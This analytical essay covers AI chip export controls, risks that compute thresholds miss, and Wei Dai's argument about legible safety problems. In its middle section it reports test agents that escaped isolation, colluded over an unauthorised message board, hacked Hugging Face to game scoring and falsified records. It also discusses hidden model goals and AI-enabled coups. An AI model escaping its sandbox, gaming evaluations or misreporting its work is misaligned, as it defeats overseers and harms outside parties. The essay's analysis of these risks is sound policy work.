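In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to selected customers in China, and the US government was to receive 25% of the revenue. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. In the 1990s officials raised the speed limit for computer exports because they thought they could no longer control the slower computers. That reason hardly applied to the H200, because only Nvidia made it.

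Few Chinese companies seem to have wanted the H200. Officials granted licences in May 2026, but according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

### Megaspeed

Some Chinese companies had probably found better chips elsewhere. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of helping China obtain restricted chips. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how the company grew. In October 2023, the Commerce Department moved to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed from a holding entity belonging to Alice Huang, a businesswoman. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified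 Nvidia partner.

Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and had never run a data centre. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The sellers did not apply for licences, because their customer was formally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

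The case became a scandal in November 2026. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang soon returned to his job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In a written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given Alice Huang confidential information.

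Senators did not learn how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire considers this the most important question, because nobody can judge the damage without knowing the number. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to know why the government had let the sales happen.

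### Renting chips

A Chinese company could use chips without smuggling them by renting them in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap with a rule in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to do it alone.

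Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally removes most of the January 2025 quota rule.

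The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer that rented all of them and ran them at 40% of their peak speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. The limit therefore rules out training the largest models abroad but still allows useful work.

The new limit applies to all the chips that Chinese customers use at a site, unlike the MTOPS limits, which missed clusters. It also treats data centres as one if their operators link them to share work. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers, so data-centre designers may soon aim to stay just under a limit, as Nvidia's chip designers did.

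Within weeks, the rule had led cloud companies to delay or cancel $12.58 billion of business, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of findings by the chip research firm of that name. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them overseas.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress want to put some of these limits into law so that a president can't trade them away. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials could still license the older H200 case by case. McGuire expects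 Congress to pass the measures by the end of the year.

The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools that China can still buy. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track where advanced chips are, which would help governments follow them after buyers resell them. A House committee approved a version in March by 42 votes to 0. Chip makers and AI companies lobbied against the Senate version, arguing that foreign customers would stop trusting American products.

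### Whether the limits have slowed China

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for bigger sites, but Huawei, which built the Horinger centre, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy for the same work. This is the clearest sign that the American limits, including those on chipmaking equipment, have had an effect.

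Comparing the largest sites probably exaggerates the gap between the countries, though. Chinese developers also use chips in smaller centres, rent them abroad and buy them from smugglers. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. The estimate is uncertain, since even Congress has not been able to establish how many chips Megaspeed alone received.

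The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would have closed without the controls, and opponents can argue that a gap of months is a poor result for four years of restrictions. Neither side can test its claim, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips. Chinese developers can also shorten the gap by distilling American models.

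Opponents of the export limits often cite DeepSeek, which trained a model close to the leading American models using chips that complied with the rules. Those chips were H800s, which Nvidia made by slowing the H100's connections to other chips so that it fell outside the 2022 definition of a restricted chip. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence that the definition was badly drawn than that a developer can do without powerful chips.

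Chinese chips are also replacing American ones, at least for running models. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in December 2026. Critics of the export controls warn that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. But if access to American chips kept Chinese companies dependent on them, more companies should have bought the H200 when they could. They may have held back because Huawei's chips had improved, because their government wanted them to buy Chinese, or because they could rent something better abroad. The new rule on renting will help distinguish these explanations, since demand for the H200 should rise if companies were renting instead of buying.

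### When the proxy becomes the goal

Gupta and Reddie argue that the controls were bound to drift, whatever their effect on China, because American officials never settled what harm they were trying to prevent. Official documents mention biological weapons, cyberattacks and military modernisation, but don't specify what an AI system would have to do to count as a weapon.

The 2022 rule does name harmful uses of the chips, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, radar jamming and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. But it does not estimate how much any of these depends on chips above the 4,800 performance threshold, or describe what evidence would show that the limit was reducing them.

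Gupta and Reddie argue that officials regulated computing power instead of the harm because it was easier to govern. Officials can inspect and license chips, while a buyer's intentions are hard to see. Research had also shown that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, so it seemed reasonable to treat it as a measure of danger. The bureau gave a more favourable explanation in 2022, writing that China's merging of civilian and military industry had made it harder to tell which items were for forbidden uses. That is a good reason to use a proxy, provided officials remember that computing power is not the harm itself.

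The proxy misses military systems that need little computing power. Gupta and Reddie describe how Ukraine's army uses small models, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China has assembled a set of images for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers, and training such a model also takes little computing power. No limit on data-centre chips would prevent either. Most armies could build such systems anyway, so these examples are a stronger objection to the belief that the chip limits contain military AI in general than to a policy meant to slow China's largest models.

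The argument concludes that a limit with no agreed purpose becomes something to bargain over. Nobody had to show that selling the H200 wouldn't cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent, because that harm had never been specified, and the debate turned to revenue and competitiveness. Events fit this well. The quotas were dropped because of complaints about burdens on industry, and the H200 went on sale in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

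But a better definition might not have stopped the sale. The law let officials grant licences, and a president who wanted a deal could have found a justification. Congress had demanded a justification for every increase in the MTOPS limit, but the limit kept rising. The numerical limit also helped critics of the H200 sale, because anyone could calculate that the chip was more than three times over it. Outsiders would have found it much harder to notice if officials had quietly relaxed their scrutiny of visiting engineers.

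Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponisation by what a system can do, or what someone intends to do with it, and using regularly updated tests to set the thresholds. Such tests could help officials decide where to set a chip limit. They could not replace the limit, because a customs officer can't test a model that a buyer hasn't trained yet, and the Chinese army won't submit its models for testing.

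### Bad measure or weak enforcement

Defenders of the controls reply that chips are still the best thing to control, because data and algorithms can be emailed across a border, while a million chips need factories, freight and a power station's worth of electricity. Gupta and Reddie themselves cite Ben Buchanan, who argued that computing power gave the United States an unusually durable advantage because so few places make advanced chips.

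On this view, smuggling shows that the government enforced a good measure badly. The Megaspeed case supports this. Nobody disputed how powerful the chips were, and a customs officer could have looked up their ratings. Officials failed to establish who controlled the company and where its chips went. A company's registered headquarters was a much poorer proxy than TPP, and the November 2026 rule still uses headquarters to decide who counts as a Chinese customer. According to McGuire, companies can also sell restricted chips without a licence to Chinese firms inside the United States.

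Enforceability was the main argument for controlling chips. If the government can't say to within several hundred thousand how many chips have reached China, the advantage over harder-to-count measures is smaller than it looked. McGuire blames much of the failure on leaving enforcement to private companies. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence. Their success will depend on whether sales staff report suspicious customers and whether managers then give up the sale, which takes skill and candour that chip ratings don't measure.

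### The safety risks behind the rules

The stated aims of the 2022 and 2023 rules were to slow China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance. The rules treat AI models as tools for these activities. They do not address developers losing control of their own systems or releasing them carelessly, and they put no duties on the American laboratories that build the most capable models. The January 2025 rule's controls on model weights came closer to addressing AI safety, since they would have limited the spread of dangerous models, but the government never enforced them.

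So the chip limits are not a failed attempt to prevent AI accidents. The critics' complaint applies to anyone who counts them as AI safety policy and concludes that the government has dealt with the subject.

The limits may still affect safety indirectly. A longer American lead would give developers more time to test their models before a rival caught up, though the export rules don't require them to use it that way. The limits could also help or hinder a future treaty. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely on a chip registry, which is easier to keep while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all the chips. If the limits lead China to build its own complete supply chain, inspectors will need Beijing's cooperation to count the chips made there.

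## AI risks that no threshold registers

A limit on chips or training compute can work as its drafters intended and still leave some dangers untouched. To identify them, we can ask of each danger what a government would have to count, whether it would trigger any current threshold, and who would notice the problem if it didn't. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a good test because the company and outside investigators have both published long accounts of it.

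### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by writing and running code, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round both restrictions and, without being told to, broke into some of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

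Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack gained them nothing.

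The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company hasn't published the model's training compute but describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its recent models, so its training compute was very probably far above every threshold in force. A compute threshold would have identified the right model and company but would not have shown that anything was going wrong.

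Other numbers might have served as warnings. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common during training. OpenAI found these patterns when it searched its records afterwards. The agents that drove the attack also used an unusually large amount of inference compute for reasoning, and no threshold counts inference compute. Only OpenAI could have counted these warning signs, and only if somebody there had thought to do so.

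In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related failure on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. Better monitoring software might have caught the intrusion sooner, but so might a stronger safety culture in which the team's observation reached those leaders.

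The damage was small compared with the catastrophes that AI laws describe. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said it "might be the last one we get".

### Which laws applied

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exemption applies once an agent has escaped from a test and is acting on real systems (MLex, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped negotiate the act, asked the Commission to explain its reading. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough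 for legal certainty".

The act arguably covers some unreleased models. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the Union, and a recital treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, concludes that the act arguably covers models used inside a company, except those the company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt.

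The Hugging Face case is difficult even on this reading. Pistillo thinks the act arguably doesn't cover testing before internal use begins, and OpenAI was only testing its model. Legislators amended the act on 8 July 2026, days before the break-in, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market.

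The Commission's AI Office, which regulates the most advanced models, has begun to investigate anyway. An Anthropic model had also gained access to three outside organisations without permission, and both Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered documents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The outcome also matters for later cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required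 OpenAI to report this incident but may not require developers to report future ones.

California's law plainly covers large unreleased models, but it may not have required a report either. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to bring it out.

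Wijk and colleagues evaluated records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception, so the incident may qualify. Whether it does depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk, which the compute threshold doesn't help with.

### Models used inside companies

Companies also use unreleased models internally, often to write code and do research. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this can be riskier than a public release. Employees may use versions without the usual safeguards, and the models may be able to edit the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders learn about a released model from users, researchers and competitors, but they know only what the company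 tells them about an internal one. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that a threshold identifies the few companies likely to have powerful unreleased models, even though it can't detect a badly supervised one, and that legislators can then impose other duties on those companies. In California, a company above both the compute and revenue thresholds must assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess risks throughout the life of a covered model.

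These duties leave a lot to the companies' judgement. California's law refers to a review before a company uses a model "extensively internally" but doesn't define extensive use. Officials receive summaries, not the test results behind them. Under the European code, detailed reports on a model are due only when the company places it on the market.

Developers also largely decide for themselves which changes to a model require a new assessment. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. No single change seems important, but by March the model may be able to do much more.

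A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers register.

Better numbers would help a little. A legislature could define extensive use by how much compute a company uses to run a model for its own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose information about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Companies could report some of the uses as figures.

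Investigators need extensive access to find out why something went wrong. METR, the research group that employs two of the Hugging Face investigators, wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

### Hidden flaws in a model's goals

A model may learn a goal that its developer didn't intend and still behave well whenever anyone tests it. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring such a flaw, and they can't detect one from a model's size. The flaw would matter more in a more capable model, however. After the break-in, OpenAI discovered that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have contributed to the attack.

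People who can look inside a model have the best chance of noticing a hidden flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model queries as an ordinary customer can, failed. The teams knew there was something to find, so a flaw that nobody planted would probably be harder to catch.

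A law can require developers above a compute threshold to search their models for hidden goals, but it can't provide a reliable way to find such goals. More skilled auditors would help, but the available methods would limit them too.

Researchers have estimated only how serious the broader danger is. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their answers don't show how much of this risk they attributed to hidden goals.

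### Small biological models

Specialised models, like some military systems, can be dangerous without much compute. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. Such models help biologists predict which mutations cause disease, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus. For this reason, Evo 2's developers did not train it on viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

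Even a much larger model of this kind would probably fall outside the European rules, as it would California's. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) explains that the EU's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality". A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk that the threshold has missed, but artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this, too, as a power over general-purpose models.

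Yet a numerical threshold could easily cover these models. Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order. A government could also regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to turn a design into a virus will usually need to order DNA. Many of the companies that make it already check orders for dangerous sequences, so they may be the first to notice a problem.

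In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts thought that compulsory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on AI models would together bring the risk down to about 0.4%. They were considering general language models, so these figures are only a rough guide to the risk from specialised models.

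### Many agents at once

Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face together did things that none could have done alone. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. All of them belonged to one company, which could in principle have watched the whole group. If agents from many companies interact in markets and on shared services, perhaps nobody will be able to watch them all.

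Something similar happened in share trading on 6 May 2010, when a large automated sale set off a reaction among other firms' trading programs. American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. A size limit on each program would probably not have helped. Exchanges soon began pausing trade in any large company's shares if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. This rule also relied on something countable, but it applied to the combined effect of the programs.

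A comparable rule for AI agents might limit how many can act on one service at a time. But it would need an operator that can count and stop the agents, and the internet as a whole has none. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without an accident. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Companies depend on workers and customers, and culture depends on people to make it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence over institutions, even where they have few formal rights. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

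Each step may make sense to whoever takes it, since a company or country that holds back could fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area can also spread to others, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, without any AI system rebelling.

People would have some defences. They don't have to be useful to vote or own property, and they could use AI to protect their interests. Norway's government gets much of its revenue from oil and still answers to its voters. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and many other oil states are less responsive to their citizens. The probability of any of this is hard to estimate.

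Governments could count parts of the process, and many already publish labour's share of national income. But they couldn't tell from a fall in that share which company to regulate, since perhaps no company had done anything wrong. California's law excludes this danger because it counts harm as catastrophic only if it arises from "a single incident".

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control and threats to fundamental rights as examples of risks that developers must address. Gradual loss of influence might fit under either. But requiring each developer to reduce the risks from its own model won't stop a trend that no single model causes, and millions of people might notice that trend without anyone being responsible for it.

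### Concentration of power

A small group might also use AI to seize power or keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) points out that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them might not refuse, and someone could secretly train those systems to be loyal to one person.

A model's training compute doesn't depend on who controls it, so a compute threshold can't register the risk that they will abuse their power. A government could measure each company's share of the world's computing power, much as competition authorities measure concentration by market share. This would identify companies able to abuse their power, but not which of them were about to do so. The danger may also come from the government itself, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government",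 which a state could hardly regulate anyway.

Rules that depend on what can be counted may even encourage concentration of power. *Mapping AI Policy* describes a trade-off in which letting anyone download powerful models could spread power more widely but make rules harder to enforce. Governments can enforce chip limits and compute thresholds largely because a few companies dominate the industry, which gives officials some reason to keep it concentrated. Employees would probably be the first to discover a secret loyalty in an AI model, as long as the company still needed enough of them.

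### Standards that slip

A company that spends an extra month testing a model bears the whole loss from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Competition could therefore make companies less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought one of the company's blog posts subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. That month OpenAI also added a statement to its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

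This is weak evidence of a general decline, because Brundage was interpreting a single blog post, and better software can make testing faster without making it worse.

The compute threshold helps identify which developers have other duties. In California, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it must not make false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. But if a company leaves the framework unchanged and tests less carefully, its own staff may be the only people who know.

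A government could instead require a minimum number of days for testing. That rule would apply equally to all competitors and so protect the careful ones, but a company could comply by leaving its model untested for that time.

### What a number can reach

Other lists of neglected risks, including Wei Dai's, are longer, but even these seven differ widely in what a rule based on something countable could do about them.

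| Risk | What a countable rule could do | Would better skills and norms help? |
|---|---|---|
| Small biological models | Cover them directly | Partly, but anyone can download some of them |
| Many interacting agents | Limit them directly on services with an operator | Partly, within each company |
| Models used inside companies | Identify who owes other duties | Yes |
| Hidden flaws in goals | Identify who owes other duties | Yes, as far as the methods allow |
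| Slipping standards | Identify who owes other duties | Yes, if competitors share the norms |
| Concentration of power | Measure some of it, but not intentions | A little, while leaders still depend on people |
| Gradual loss of influence | Measure some of it, without showing whom to regulate | Very little |

The last two risks are weaker examples for critics of countable policy than they might expect, because better training and habits in laboratories would do little about either. Engineers who report every fault can still build excellent systems that make workers unnecessary or obey the wrong person. Reducing these risks would probably take laws about taxes, elections and the command of armed forces, rather than compute thresholds or safety culture.

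The critics' case is stronger for the three risks in the middle of the table. For these, a compute threshold can identify the right companies, but safety then depends on whether their staff look for problems, recognise them and get someone to act.

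## Whether solving visible safety problems brings deployment forward

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) questions whether a laboratory's staff make everyone safer when they find and fix a safety problem. Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, and he had been wondering why.

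The argument is about legible problems, whereas critics of countable policy are concerned with legible policy tools. Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable. Scott's definition is stricter because it requires a record that an outside authority can act on. The risk of a model helping a terrorist is legible in Dai's sense even if nobody has measured how often it happens, because any executive can see why a model shouldn't do it.

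The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand seems unsolved.
2. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward.
3. Problems that leaders don't understand won't delay the release, so researchers have less time to solve them.
4. If those hidden problems could cause a catastrophe, work on the visible ones may do more harm than good.

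Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, meaning those that leaders already understand, has "low or even negative expected value", much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai argues that making a hidden problem understandable is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying AI. It is also better than trying to solve the problem while it is obscure, since a company may never adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise. Once leaders understand a problem, Dai suggests, the people working on it should consider moving to one that leaders don't yet see.

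### Wei Dai's hidden problems

When readers asked Wei Dai for examples of hidden problems, he was reluctant at first because most people would dismiss a truly hidden problem as not a real one. Soon afterwards, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), he listed 25 problems he had tried to explain over the years.

Some problems are philosophical, such as what makes anything right or wrong, and how philosophical reasoning works. Others concern people's weaknesses. AI might corrupt people by giving them power, or manipulate them, intentionally or not. Human morality may owe a lot to competition for status, with frightening results. The strategic problems include the difficulty of winning a race while taking safety seriously, and the possibility that AI will help large organisations coordinate so well that power becomes concentrated in a few of them.

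Manipulation has since received some attention. In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sorted AI risks into malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2026) added harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, using terms from the EU's Code of Practice. But the company defines it as the misuse of a manipulative model to cause large-scale harm, which leaves out the unintentional manipulation that also worries Wei Dai. Researchers have also studied concentration of power, including AI-enabled coups.

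In November 2025 Wei Dai thought hardly anyone had noticed the problem of whether AI systems will be good at philosophy. The research group Forethought has since interviewed him about it for *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an episode on whether AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its skill at coding and science. In another episode, Forethought discusses whether people could tell if an AI were better at philosophy than they are. These are signs of interest among researchers, who don't decide when to release a model.

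Wei Dai doubted that anyone could explain all 25 problems to the people who matter. He suggested it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so judging a release only by the visible ones is very risky.

### Leaders who wait and leaders who don't

Suppose a company's system has one visible problem and one hidden one, and that releasing it with the hidden problem unsolved would certainly cause a catastrophe. The chance that researchers have solved the hidden problem grows by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 40% after four years and 60% after six. Researchers will solve the visible problem in six years, or in four if more of them work on it.

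If the leaders wait for a solution to the visible problem, the extra work brings the release forward by two years and lowers the chance that the release is safe from 60% to 40%. The work has no offsetting benefit, because the leaders would have waited anyway.

Now suppose the leaders will release the system after four years whatever happens, and the visible problem, if unsolved, has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. The extra work then raises the chance of a safe release from 28% (40% × 70%) to 40%.

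| | Chance of a safe release without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for a solution | 60% | 40% |
| Leaders release after four years regardless | 28% | 40% |

The extra work loses 20 points if the leaders wait and gains 12 if they don't. Someone who can't tell whether the leaders will wait should avoid the work only if the chance that they will is above 37.5%. The numbers are invented, but most objections to Wei Dai's argument amount to changing one of them.

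### Doubts about waiting

Many people who replied to the post doubted that leaders wait for safety problems to be solved. One commenter said that serious safety problems were plainly unsolved and nobody was stopping, and added that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would make leaders release a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

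xAI also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment on hidden goals, called this "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could see that the report was missing.

Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems do delay releases. He thought that for most companies these include a model expressing a desire to cause human extinction or helping build biological weapons, and that for xAI the main one was probably "wokeness". This reply preserves the argument's logic but limits it to much less safety work. As another commenter pointed out, Anthropic is very unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave is mediocre. Without Carlsmith's work, that document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

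OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes safety tests that can block a launch, most of which check whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model. The company had used its tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress than to block launches. So Wei Dai's first premise was roughly true of misuse at OpenAI in early 2025, but mostly false of deception.

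If leaders don't wait, Wei Dai's warning and his advice are both weaker. Explaining the hidden problem to the leaders in the second example would not delay the release. It would help only by drawing more researchers to the problem or by persuading someone who could overrule the leaders.

Work on a visible problem can also delay a release, by showing that the problem is worse than leaders thought. One commenter gave the example of research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. If attacks keep beating defences, that is an argument for caution. Another commenter noted that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a later release date would not have stopped them.

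### Whether fixes help or hinder deeper work

At OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He has offered another defence of work on visible problems. As Wei Dai restates it, researchers may need to learn to make today's models do what people want before they can do the same for models too capable for people to check.

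In the first example, suppose the extra work also taught researchers enough to speed up progress on the hidden problem from 10 points a year to 15. They would reach a 60% chance of having solved it after four years instead of six, so the earlier release would not add risk. Wei Dai responded by asking whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. But obscure problems tend to be hard to make progress on. One commenter argued that the best time to study a danger is when researchers can produce it in an experiment, which is also when everyone can see it.

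The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who was not much concerned about false confidence, thought that people who fix visible problems often make the hidden ones worse. His main example was RLHF, where a model that learns from people's approval may learn to please them instead of doing what is good for them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Since another reward signal had been restraining the flattery, the episode is better evidence against a badly chosen reward than against reinforcement learning from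 human feedback (RLHF) in general.

Wentworth's objection doesn't depend on whether leaders wait. Even if they release after four years regardless, the extra work does net harm if it cuts the chance of solving the hidden problem from 40% to below 28%. This possibility is more troubling for safety researchers than Wei Dai's, which they can dismiss if they believe executives won't wait.

Wentworth was also suspicious of the form of Wei Dai's argument, which warns against plainly good work because other people may respond badly to it. The standard reply, which he didn't fully endorse, is that "good things are good". Wei Dai answered that capability researchers could say the same, since their work also does harm only if somebody releases a system too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capability research directly builds the dangerous thing.

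The standard reply does not refute the worry that solving visible safety problems brings deployment forward, but it sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who would leave such problems unsolved. Fixing a known danger has a fairly certain benefit, while estimating the harm from earlier deployment means guessing what executives would otherwise have done. If a researcher holds back a fix because of a wrong guess, the danger remains and deployment comes no later.

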